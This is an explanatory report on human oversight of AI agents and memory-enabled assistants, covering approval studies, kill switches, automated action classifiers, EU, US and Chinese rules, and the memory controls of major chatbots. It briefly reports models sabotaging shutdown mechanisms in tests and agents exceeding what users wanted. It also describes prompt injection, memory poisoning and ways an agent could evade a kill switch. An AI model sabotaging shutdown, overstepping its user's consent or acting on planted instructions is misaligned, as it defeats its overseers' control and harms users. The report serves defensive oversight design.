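An agent's request for approval can look harmless when the danger lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable.

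Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of request on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each kind. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about malicious requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact inputs, the user's original instructions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
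| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of arranging those facts is less certain. After adjustment, the last design reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ranged from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, both designs led to unsafe approvals in 7 of 30 cases.

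Reviewers would probably miss more malicious requests in daily use than in this study, because half of the study's requests were malicious and reviewing them was the participants' only job. The design is still worth copying. For the clinic booking, it would quote the user's request and then state that the form would send the clinic the word "migraine", taken from a conversation on 18 April. The user could open that conversation to check.

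Li and colleagues likewise found that warnings work best when they interrupt the task and are easy to verify. Many security warnings increased people's trust in the agent, perhaps because the warnings made it look transparent.

### Watching and interrupting

In Anthropic's usage data for Claude Code, experienced users approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often. People with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (stretches of work between the agent's start and stop), and more experienced users did so in around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

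That is plausible, but most interruptions probably had little to do with danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many harmful actions the interruptions prevented.

Turn length also limits what users can achieve by watching an agent. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes at their peak in early January 2026. A short turn may finish before the user has understood it. Few people will watch a screen for 45 minutes, and nobody watches an assistant that starts work when an email arrives at night.

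Of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its API, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would produce about eight requests per 1,000 calls. Claude produced these estimates by assessing each call in isolation, and could not always distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo. An assistant that mostly sends messages and makes bookings would have a higher share of irreversible actions.

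AI companies have reached similar conclusions about which actions should require human approval. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity told NIST that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability. Microsoft argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. All three companies sell agents, and customers like agents that interrupt them less, but evidence from controlled studies supports the same conclusion.

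### Can an agent defeat its kill switch?

A legal scholar writing for Stanford Law School criticises the kill switches and checkpoints in the Berkeley profile. According to the article's title, kill switches don't work if the agent writes the policy, but the text never describes an agent doing this.

The claim is correct but incomplete. An assistant that could edit the list of actions that need approval could indeed remove bookings from it, but users can also accidentally let an agent decide what it may do without approval. If a standing rule allows any Python program, the agent controls what the rule permits because it writes the program.

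The remedy is to keep the policy, the credentials and the stop control outside the agent's reach. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners bar agents from changing their own privileges and recommend constraints that agents can't override. An operator can then stop the clinic assistant by blocking its tool calls and revoking its tokens, whatever the model does. Stanford Law School notes that the Berkeley profile cites tests in which models sabotaged shutdown mechanisms, so a stop control shouldn't rely on the model's cooperation.

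Separation works only while the boundary is intact, and the boundary around OpenAI's models failed in July 2026. An agent with broad computer access could copy a token elsewhere before anyone shuts the agent down, which is another reason to use short-lived credentials.

The scholar also objects that stopping a parent agent doesn't stop its sub-agents. Any switch that ends only one program has this gap. The six agencies recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it. If the registry also recorded which agent created each sub-agent, an operator could remove the clinic assistant and all its sub-agents together. But the operator couldn't stop an agent that belonged to the railway, and could only ask the railway to cancel the task.

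The scholar also objects that the profile's checkpoints come too late. Some depend on thresholds, such as the number of calls an agent has made or how long it has worked unsupervised. If a checkpoint comes after every 50 calls, a harmful booking on the fifth call would go through. The scholar would instead require approval before specified actions, which is clearly better for a booking or a payment.

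The clinic assistant's reasoning may be continuous, but each tool call passes through ordinary software that can hold it for approval. The scholar therefore goes too far in arguing that agents don't work in discrete steps where a checkpoint could fit. The scholar's own approval gate, one of 48 controls in a personal catalogue, also relies on holding tool calls. A gate on each action can still come too late to change a plan, because the user may have bought a train ticket before the assistant asks about the hotel. It makes sense to ask for approval of the plan as well, especially since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions.

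### Letting software review the requests

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user chose another default. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project. A language-model classifier reviews most other actions.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results from its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for an action, and instructions planted in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower one rechecks whatever the first one flags. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to a person.

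In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed code doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. The full system blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

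Other systems also suggest that automated review can work without constant interruptions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that its classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats lead to an interruption. Hossain and colleagues used their monitor, which tracks where each file's contents came from, to block actions automatically. For one agent, this reduced unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%.

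An everyday assistant is harder to review than a coding agent. A classifier like Anthropic's could check the user's request for an appointment and the assistant's choice of Northside, but not the promotional email behind that choice. If it blocked every booking with a detail the user hadn't specified, it would block most useful bookings. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

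Automated review leaves people with the rare, difficult cases, which they may have had little practice handling. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems erodes the skills that oversight requires. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving some decisions for people and limiting how many requests each reviewer handles. When requests exceed the limit, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. A person using a single assistant at home can't add reviewers, so the assistant would have to wait.

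## Which rules reach a conversational assistant that remembers its user

Many assistants answer questions but can't take actions such as making a booking. Some remember details between sessions, such as their user's migraines. Whether the rules on logging, permissions, reversal and override apply to an assistant depends on whether it can act, what the provider sells it for and what personal data it holds.

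Three versions of the clinic assistant differ in their memory and tools. A plain chatbot answers questions about migraines and starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, although its provider may keep old conversations on a server. A remembering chatbot adds saved memories and searchable chat history but can't reach outside systems. The full clinic assistant has both memory and tools, so it can read mail and make bookings.

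In the table, "law" means a binding duty, "contract" means a duty that exists only if an agreement creates it, and "advice" means no duty. The table includes two laws on companion chatbots, California's SB 243 and China's interim measures on human-like interaction services.

| Source of rules | Controls it deals with | Plain chatbot | Remembering chatbot | Clinic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
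| AI Act, Articles 12 and 14 | Logging, override | Law if high-risk (disputed) | Law if high-risk (disputed) | Law if high-risk (disputed) |
| GDPR | Permissions, reversal; indirectly logging; override of some decisions | Law | Law | Law |
| US state privacy laws | Permissions, reversal | Law for businesses in scope | Law for businesses in scope | Law for businesses in scope |
| California's SB 243 | None of the four | Probably outside | Probably in scope (disputed) | Probably in scope (disputed) |
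| China's measures | All four, in part | Law if a companion | Law if a companion | Probably outside |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Mainly override | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Mainly logging | Contract | Contract | Contract |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | All four | Outside | Outside (disputed) | Advice |
| IMDA | All four | Outside | Outside | Advice |
| DTA addendum | All four | Outside | Advice to agencies, on memory (disputed) | Advice to agencies |
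| Berkeley profile and OWASP Top 10 | Mainly permissions, override | Outside | Outside (disputed) | Advice |
| NIST overlays | No draft yet | Planned assistant overlay | Planned assistant overlay | Planned single-agent overlay |

### Guidance written for agents

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe generative AI as creating text, images, audio or video for people to use or act on. An agent also connects to other software, and can plan and act without human intervention. By this definition, a chatbot that remembers its user is generative AI rather than an agent, because a person has to carry out whatever it suggests.

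Its cell in the table is debatable because the agencies also list memory as a component of an agent, and they treat each component as another way in for attackers. Someone can plant "prefers Northside" in a chatbot's memory as easily as in an agent's. The agencies' advice on monitoring memory therefore makes sense for the chatbot too, but their advice on short-lived credentials doesn't apply because the chatbot has no credentials.

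The agencies' examples, such as the deleted firewall logs and the altered contracts, involve changes to other systems rather than to an assistant's notes about its user. One could still argue that a chatbot acts when it saves a memory by calling a tool, as many do, but that reading would classify almost every chatbot with memory as an agent.

Memory alone doesn't bring a chatbot into Singapore's framework, because IMDA treats memory as something that agents share with simpler applications. The framework addresses organisations that deploy agents, which includes a company that offers the clinic assistant to the public but not the user at home. IMDA expects the company to tell users what the agent can do, what data it can access and what they are responsible for. People who use a chatbot with memory have just as much need to know what data it can access, but the framework doesn't extend to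 them.

The Berkeley profile and OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications also concern agents. But the memory poisoning described in OWASP's list is a danger even in a system without tools, so a chatbot developer could reasonably follow that entry anyway. OWASP has a separate list for language-model applications, which covers leaks of sensitive information and weaknesses in embedding stores.

### Guidance that also covers chatbots

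The DTA writes in its introduction to the addendum that some criteria, such as those on memory management, may also apply to AI that isn't agentic. An Australian agency whose public chatbot remembers its users should therefore at least consider the criterion on what to store, how long to keep it and how to purge it. The table marks this cell as disputed because "may" leaves the decision to the agency. The addendum doesn't cover a private company that offers the same chatbot to consumers.

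NIST's planned control overlays include one for generative assistants, separate from the two for agents. If NIST keeps that division, a chatbot that remembers its user will come under the assistant overlay, and NIST will have to include memory controls in more than one overlay. The overlays concern the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, which covers a stolen or poisoned memory store well but is a weaker fit for a true fact that turns up in the wrong conversation, especially when no outsider has broken in.

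NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 cover all kinds of AI systems, including conversational assistants that remember their users. To be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation must state which of the standard's listed controls it applies and justify omitting the others. Event logging is one of those controls, so a certified provider must justify leaving it out. A hospital can require the certificate in its contract with a provider, but a person who signs up at home accepts the provider's standard terms.

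### When a chatbot is high-risk in the EU

The AI Act's articles on event logs and human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its use, so having memory or tools does not by itself make an assistant high-risk.

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product that EU rules require an independent body to assess, or a safety component of such a product. A chatbot that its maker sells for diagnosing migraines would probably be a medical device of this kind. A system can also be high-risk because of how it is used. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes ranking job applicants, but not discussing headaches or booking a follow-up visit at a patient's request. An assistant with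 a voice mode could be high-risk if it infers users' emotions from their voices, because the list covers emotion recognition based on biometric data.

Whether an assistant counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which authorities work out from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose assistant counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The risk is greatest where the system can feasibly do high-risk tasks and people can be expected to ask for them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the provider's advertisements show the assistant sorting CVs.

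Read literally, this passage would make many of today's general assistants high-risk, with or without memory. That is hard to reconcile with the draft's statement that the category is limited and proportionate. Providers can avoid this classification by clearly excluding the listed uses in all their materials. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

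Personal memory can affect whether a system with a listed use is exempt from the category. Such a system can be exempt if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The European Commission gives the example of software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. But a system that profiles people is never exempt. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate things such as people's health, preferences, reliability or behaviour. The school's software would lose the exemption if it also used remembered conversations to predict which applicants would work hard.

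An assistant can store a fact about its user without profiling them. If it saves "has migraines" because the user said so, it records a statement, but if it infers "probably has migraines" from a search for neurologists and a cancelled dinner, it evaluates the person. Many assistants with memory do both. However, profiling only removes an exemption, so a chatbot with a detailed profile of its user but no listed use stays outside the high-risk category.

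Providers can't avoid the rules by dividing work among several agents. The Commission would judge linked agents as one system if together they serve a listed purpose, even if one of them only files documents. Requiring human approval doesn't change a system's category either, because the category depends on what the system is for. A company that buys a general assistant and turns it into a recruitment tool can become responsible for the provider's duties.

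The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for systems that qualify as high-risk through product law. Its transitional rule could matter as much as the delay, because it generally exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market when its duties begin, until its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Providers revise their assistants so often that few are likely to keep the exemption for long, and adding persistent memory might itself count as a significant change.

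### What Article 50 requires of other chatbots

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, covers all three versions, whether or not they are high-risk. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. An exception applies where this is obvious, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit it to cases that leave almost no doubt. A provider whose chatbot is open to the general public, including children and people with little experience of AI, can't rely on this exception.

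One prominent notice before the first exchange will usually be enough. The European Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings, such as health advice, AI companions and situations where people need to keep control over an agent's actions. A chatbot that remembers its user and discusses migraines with them every week would probably need to repeat the notice.

According to the Commission, an agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If the clinic assistant emails the clinic's receptionist, the message should identify the sender as an AI acting for the patient. This duty doesn't apply if the assistant sends the booking straight to the clinic's software and nobody is meant to read the output. If the provider can't tell in advance whether a person will be involved, it should build the agent to identify itself whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing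 with one. The agent should also identify itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation.

The Commission suggests that agents could prove their identity and authority with electronic attestations from the EU Digital Identity Wallet. That would help a clinic that can't otherwise tell whether a patient or an agent using the patient's password has logged in.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, with exceptions for minor editing. Systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

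None of this gives the user a log, a permission setting, an undo button or a way to stop a booking. The duty to reveal what a chatbot remembers comes from data protection law rather than Article 50, and the Commission treats the two as separate.

The 2026 amendments also add a new reason to keep conversations. The EU's AI Office now supervises most assistants whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office may order an operator to retain all the data the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. Such an order rests on EU law, unlike the American order to preserve ChatGPT conversations, so a provider could rely on it to refuse a request to erase the data it covers.

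### Data protection law

The GDPR applies to organisations that process personal data by automated means, whether they call the product a chatbot, a companion or an agent. Even a chatbot without memory processes personal data while it answers. The law matters more when the assistant remembers its user, because the provider then holds stored data that it must protect, disclose on request and eventually delete.

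Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it later in a way that conflicts with them. A user might mention migraines to get help preparing for a neurologist's appointment. If the provider has explained that saved memories personalise later answers, it can probably use that fact when the user asks about sleep. Using it to choose advertisements for painkillers would be a new purpose that needs its own justification. Purpose limitation restricts how data is used, as the scope field on a stored memory does, but much more loosely. "Personalising your experience" might cover using the fact to help with a hairdresser's appointment as well as a medical one, so the software still needs limits of its own.

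The right of access lets people obtain a copy of their data, together with the purposes, the planned storage period and, if the data didn't come from them, any available information on its source. It also covers recipients, and in *Österreichische Post* (2023) the Court of Justice held that people can normally learn who actually received their data, not just what kind of organisation did. The clinic assistant's user could therefore ask which clinics received the word "migraine". The GDPR doesn't prescribe an audit log for agents, but a provider without a similar record of outgoing data would struggle to answer.

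Health data has stronger protection. An organisation may process it only under a specific exception, and for a consumer assistant the most realistic one is the user's explicit consent. In a Lithuanian case decided in 2022, the Court of Justice extended this protection to information that reveals sensitive facts indirectly, so a request for a neurologist's address might qualify. The rule is easier to apply to memory than to conversation, because the provider can't know what a message contains before it arrives, but the software can request consent before it saves "has migraines".

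The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's purely personal or household activities. This exemption covers a user who tells the assistant about a sister's depression so that it can suggest a birthday present, but not the provider that stores the information. The sister therefore has rights over the stored entry, even if she doesn't know it exists. The exemption has the widest effect when the model and its memory run entirely on the user's own computer, because then no provider holds the data. A self-employed physiotherapist who uses an assistant to remember patients isn't exempt.

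The AI Act makes a similar distinction. A private user has none of a deployer's duties, such as supervising a high-risk system or keeping its logs, but the provider's duties still apply. The Commission regards any activity that brings regular economic benefit as professional, so the physiotherapist would not be exempt here either.

If the clinic runs the assistant for its patients, it usually decides why and how to use their data, including what the assistant remembers about them, and the company that provides the model processes the data on the clinic's behalf. The GDPR then requires a contract that obliges the company to follow the clinic's documented instructions, keep the data secure and delete or return it when the service ends.

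The GDPR also provides a limited form of human override. People generally have a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Where an exception allows such a decision, they can usually demand human intervention and contest the outcome. These protections might apply if a clinic's agent refused urgent appointments by itself, but would not apply if a patient's own assistant chose a Tuesday appointment over a Thursday one.

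In the US, many of the comparable rights come from state laws. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents find out what a business holds about them, correct or delete it, stop its sale and limit some uses of sensitive information. It covers inferences that a business uses to build a profile, so it applies to a summary such as "anxious about her health" as well as to the user's own words. The Act applies to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million and to those that trade in large amounts of personal data, which leaves out many small developers.

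Several other states, including Virginia and Colorado, require consent before a business processes sensitive data such as a diagnosis. Washington's My Health My Data Act goes further for health information by covering inferences, setting no revenue threshold, and entitling people to a list of the third parties that received their data. As in *Österreichische Post*, a provider can't produce that list unless it has recorded where the data went.

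### Companion-chatbot laws

California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. A general assistant with memory can probably sustain such a relationship, even if its provider doesn't sell it as a companion, whereas a chatbot that forgets everything is unlikely to. The statute excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance, so an assistant may fall outside the exclusion if someone uses it both to plan a holiday and to talk about a divorce.

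The definition in New York's law on AI companions explicitly includes retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the relationship, along with asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. It leaves out systems that their makers primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical help, so the same assistant could count as a companion in California but not in New York.

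As enacted, SB 243 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could be misled, maintain a protocol for responding to suicidal thoughts, and give extra protection to users they know to be minors. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and the reports may not contain personal information. The law does not address how long operators may keep conversations, or whether users can see or delete them. Californians' rights over stored conversations come from the state's privacy act.

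China's measures, in force since 15 July 2026, regulate stored conversations. The law firm Latham & Watkins summarizes the duties in Article 16 in *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Providers must protect conversations with safeguards such as encryption and access controls. They may not share conversations with third parties unless the law allows it or the user explicitly consents. Users must be able to copy and delete their chat history. Providers also need separate consent, or another legal basis, before they train models on sensitive information from conversations.

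Other articles require providers to keep network logs in line with existing law and to end the interaction promptly when the user asks to leave. A companion may not prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving. Letting the user leave is a modest form of human override, but it suits a product that can do harm without calling a tool.

The measures cover only services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude work assistants, customer service and question-answering, so they probably don't cover the clinic assistant. A provider that adds a companion feature to an existing assistant must carry out a safety assessment before launch. Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers outside China. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm, but authorities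 can also order a provider to stop the service.

### Does memory alone justify the controls for agents?

One reason to think so is that advice has consequences. Suppose the chatbot's memory contains "prefers Northside" and the user asks which clinic to ring. If the chatbot suggests Northside and the user makes the call, the result is the same wrong appointment that an agent would have booked. The companies that Microsoft found planting recommendations wanted this kind of influence, which doesn't require an assistant with a booking tool.

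*Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader version of the argument, objecting that research on agents concentrates on changes to software or the physical world and neglects changes in the person. An assistant with memory can offer useful continuity, but long use may also encourage dependence or manipulation, particularly among minors and vulnerable people. If effects on the person count, a chatbot that gives health advice every week for a year does more than an agent that moves a meeting. The paper is a research proposal and doesn't measure how often these harms occur, but it sensibly recommends that assistants keep only what an agreed purpose needs and let the person correct it.

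Memory also makes a leak worse. A saved profile lists the user's illnesses, worries and relatives in one place, so a thief doesn't have to read through old conversations to find them, as they would with a chatbot that has no memory.

When an assistant only gives advice, however, the user decides whether to act on it. They can ignore the suggestion of Northside, ask a friend or ring two clinics, and if they don't follow the suggestion, there is nothing to reverse. This protection is weaker than it sounds, since few participants in Li and colleagues' experiment noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. Still, many of the controls for agents don't apply to a chatbot, because it has no credentials to revoke and no bookings to cancel.

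The case for treating agents and chatbots alike fails for logging. An agent's log can concentrate on tool calls, which are mostly routine, but a full record of what a chatbot read and did is the conversation itself. Keeping that record for six months would create a second copy of everything the user had confided. Investigators, thieves and courts could obtain the copy even after the user had deleted the conversation. People who know about the copy may also avoid asking about a symptom that frightens them.

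Safety laws can add to this pressure. China's measures require providers to recognise when a user is in danger, notify a guardian or emergency contact, and let parents see summaries of how their children use the service. These duties may save lives, but they also require software to examine people's most private conversations closely and pass some of what it finds to others. The annual count of referrals required by SB 243 is far less intrusive, though it does less for any one person.

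It seems best to decide on each control separately. Rules on who may write a memory, what it may be used for and how the user can remove it are worth having in any assistant that remembers. Approval makes sense before the assistant saves a health-related memory, but not before it gives an answer. It would usually be enough to log that a health-related memory contributed to a reply, without recording the text of either. If the user wanted a problem investigated, they could supply the text, since they can normally still open the conversation.

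A record that omits the text of conversations can still reveal private information, such as that someone consults the assistant about their health at three every morning. The provider could delete records of use after a few weeks and keep only a record of where each memory came from.

The origin of each memory entry is worth recording even for a chatbot that can only talk, because providers add tools to products that people already use. Once a chatbot with memory gains access to a calendar and a booking service, the guidance for agents applies to it, and entries collected over several years under lighter rules begin to influence its actions. If the provider didn't record where those entries came from at the time, it probably can't find out later.

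## What deployed assistants let users see, change and undo

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all keep personal details between conversations, and users depend on each company's settings to control them. Suppose the user with migraines has an account with each assistant, and each has stored both the migraines and the false preference for Northside. The user can usually find and delete both entries, though this may take several steps. Finding out which answers relied on them is harder, and restoring the memory as it was last month is harder still. Any description of these controls needs a date, because Anthropic changed several of Claude's settings between August and November 2026 alone.

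### What an assistant saves by default

Claude's memory is on by default for individual accounts. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, as it stood on 23 November 2026, Claude saves topics during a chat but leaves out sensitive subjects, such as health, religion and politics, unless the user turns on a separate setting. With that setting on, a notice appears each time Claude saves a sensitive detail, such as "has migraines". Older versions of the mobile app can't show the notice, so Claude doesn't save sensitive topics there. It never saves immigration status, criminal history or the numbers of identity documents and financial accounts, even if the user asks.

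Google is less cautious about health information in Gemini. Its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and the accompanying answers, last updated in October 2026, warn that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise later ones. Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses* says that Google switched this setting on by default when it extended the feature to all users in Canada. In the EU and the UK, Google cites users' consent as its legal basis for memory. Google says connections to other apps, such as Gmail, are off by default.

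Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for workplaces, also had memory on by default in May 2026, when the feature was still in preview. When Copilot saves a preference, it shows the user a "Memory updated" notice.

These defaults largely determine what gets stored, since Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly asked for very few of the entries in their audit. Claude's approach seems the best of these for health information, but a user who never finds the setting has to explain their migraines again in every conversation.

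### Lists and summaries

The four companies' descriptions, all from 2026, compare as follows.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Microsoft 365 Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 October | 23 November | 26 October | 14 May |
| What the user can inspect | A summary, or a list of saved memories | A list of topics | A summary | A list of saved memories |
| A chat that adds nothing to memory | Temporary chat | Incognito chat, or memory off for one chat | Temporary chat | Temporary chat |
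| How long some data remains | Logs of deleted memories: up to 30 days | Incognito chats: 30 days or longer | Temporary chats: 72 hours | Details inferred from deleted chats: up to 7 days |
| What administrators can do | Manage memory settings | Switch memory off, but not open members' memories | Control the activity settings of work accounts (March) | Switch memory off; search, export and delete memories |

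The summary is easier to read than a long list, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or derived from sources that it doesn't show individually. If it omitted the preference for Northside, a user who checked it would wrongly conclude that the memory was clean. Some users can switch back to the older list of saved memories, which shows separate entries but doesn't cover everything that ChatGPT can draw from past chats.

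*Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on 10 November that Google officially offered Gemini's new memory summary only to adults in the US with a paid plan, though it also worked on a free account outside the US. According to *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026), users without the summary have to ask Gemini what it remembers, and the answers are inconsistent and incomplete.

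Ellis also told Gemini to delete the fact that Ellis had two cats. Gemini could then no longer report the number of cats, but it could still report that Ellis had changed something about cats. This was one trial with a harmless fact. Such a trace would matter more for a medical fact, because "the user removed a detail about migraines" reveals most of what the user wanted to erase.

### Removing one fact

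None of the four products lets users remove a fact everywhere with a single button. In ChatGPT, the user has to delete the saved memory and the chat in which they first mentioned the migraines. They also have to remove the fact from the summary, any other chats (including archived ones), uploaded files and connected apps. In Claude, deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it.

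Microsoft 365 Copilot keeps saved memories separate from the details it infers from old chats. Microsoft tells users who want to remove inferred details to switch off personalisation from chat history, which deletes all of them, or to contact their IT administrator. A user who wanted to remove details about their migraines, for example, could also delete every chat that mentioned them, and the inferred details should disappear within seven days.

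The user therefore does by hand what software could do automatically if it kept good records of derived items. Missing one place can undo the work. For example, if a user turns ChatGPT's memory off and then back on, it may create new memories from chats still in the history.

Switching memory off also has different effects in different products. Pausing Claude's memory keeps every entry, while resetting it permanently deletes them all. In the consumer version of Copilot that Microsoft released on 18 August, switching memory off leaves the saved memories in place until the user deletes them. Switching off ChatGPT's use of chat history deletes what ChatGPT derived from the chats, which can take 30 days, but keeps the chats themselves and the saved memories. ChatGPT also has an option called "Don't mention this again", which hides a fact without deleting its source.

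Users cannot delete every copy of their chats. Google has people review a sample of Gemini chats to improve its services, and keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years even if the user deletes the originals. It first disconnects them from the user's account, but this protects privacy less if the text itself identifies the person, as a message about a named patient's appointment at a named clinic might. Google deletes unreviewed chats after 18 months by default, and users can shorten this to three months.

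### Keeping one part of life out of another

A project is a group of chats on one subject. In August, Anthropic described each Claude project as having its own memory, separate from other projects and from ordinary chats. By November, Claude could use a project's memory in chats outside projects, and the account's general memory inside a project, though it still couldn't use one project's memory in another. To restore the full separation, users have to turn off "Use account memory" for each project. Someone who set up a project in the summer to discuss a divorce might not expect it to influence a later chat about holidays.

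OpenAI offers project-only memory, which stops information from passing into or out of a project's memory. Its advice to healthcare organisations describes this option, but their main problem is that ChatGPT's newer memory isn't covered by the contract that US health-privacy law requires before a company handles patients' data. OpenAI tells these customers not to enter such data when using the newer memory. A clinic that followed this instruction couldn't let ChatGPT remember a patient's migraines, even in a project used only for that patient.

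For a single sensitive conversation, the user can open a chat that adds nothing to memory. The details differ in ways that are easy to miss:

- Claude's per-chat memory switch works only before the first message. The chat stays in the history, where a later search can find it, so the migraines could still come up again.
- Claude's incognito chats stay out of both memory and history. But Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* explains that the company keeps them for at least 30 days, and that the owner of a workplace account can export them.
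- ChatGPT's temporary chats can still use existing memories unless the user selects "Unpersonalized". A user who saves one turns it into an ordinary chat, which memory can then draw on.
- Gemini has a switch that stops personalisation in one chat. In March, Google warned that Gemini could still use that chat to personalise others, so a user who wants to leave no trace needs a temporary chat instead.

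Information can also move between products. Consumer Copilot's chats can help personalise Bing, Edge and MSN, and its personalised advertisements may draw on chat history and saved memories. A user who told Copilot about migraines to prepare for a doctor's visit could therefore see an advertisement for painkillers. Users can turn off this sharing and the personalised advertisements, but each has its own switch. Google says that it doesn't currently use Gemini chats to show advertisements.

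### Which memory shaped an answer

ChatGPT can show "Sources" below a personalised reply. These may include a past chat, a saved memory, a file or a connected email, and the user can often open the source, correct it or delete it. If ChatGPT recommended Northside because of a promotional email, the user might find that out here. Of the features in the four products, Sources is the closest to the log column that lists what was available to the model. But OpenAI warns that Sources may not show everything that shaped the reply, so an empty list doesn't prove that memory had no effect.

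Gemini usually adds a similar label when it uses saved information, although Google says in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* that the label is sometimes wrong. Claude links to old conversations that it finds by searching, but Anthropic doesn't describe any such links for saved topics.

Google's March instructions for Gemini included a more useful option, "Try without personalization", which generates the reply again without the user's personal information. This is a simple version of the experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend. If Northside disappears from the second reply, the user has reason to suspect that a stored preference influenced the first. The evidence is weak, because two replies can differ by chance and the option removes all personal information at once. But the test takes one click and doesn't depend on the model's explanation of its reply.

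Users have less information when memory affects an action. ChatGPT may add remembered details, such as a location or a diet, to a web search, so a stored fact can leave the conversation before the user sees any reply. Claude's memory carries over to Cowork, a product that performs tasks. When starting a task, the user chooses whether it may use memory and can't change this later. If they notice halfway through that Claude is relying on the wrong clinic, they can tell Claude the right one or start again.

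Gemini can make phone calls for its user on some Pixel phones, and it first asks the user to confirm the information it plans to share. In the clinic booking, the user could remove "migraine" before anyone at the clinic heard it. For other actions, users can choose between "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow", and can stop a task or take over the browser. Google tells users to supervise Gemini closely because it may make purchases or share data unexpectedly. These controls would let the user prevent a booking at Northside, but as Google describes them, they wouldn't show that Gemini had chosen the clinic because of a stored preference.

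### Going back to an earlier memory

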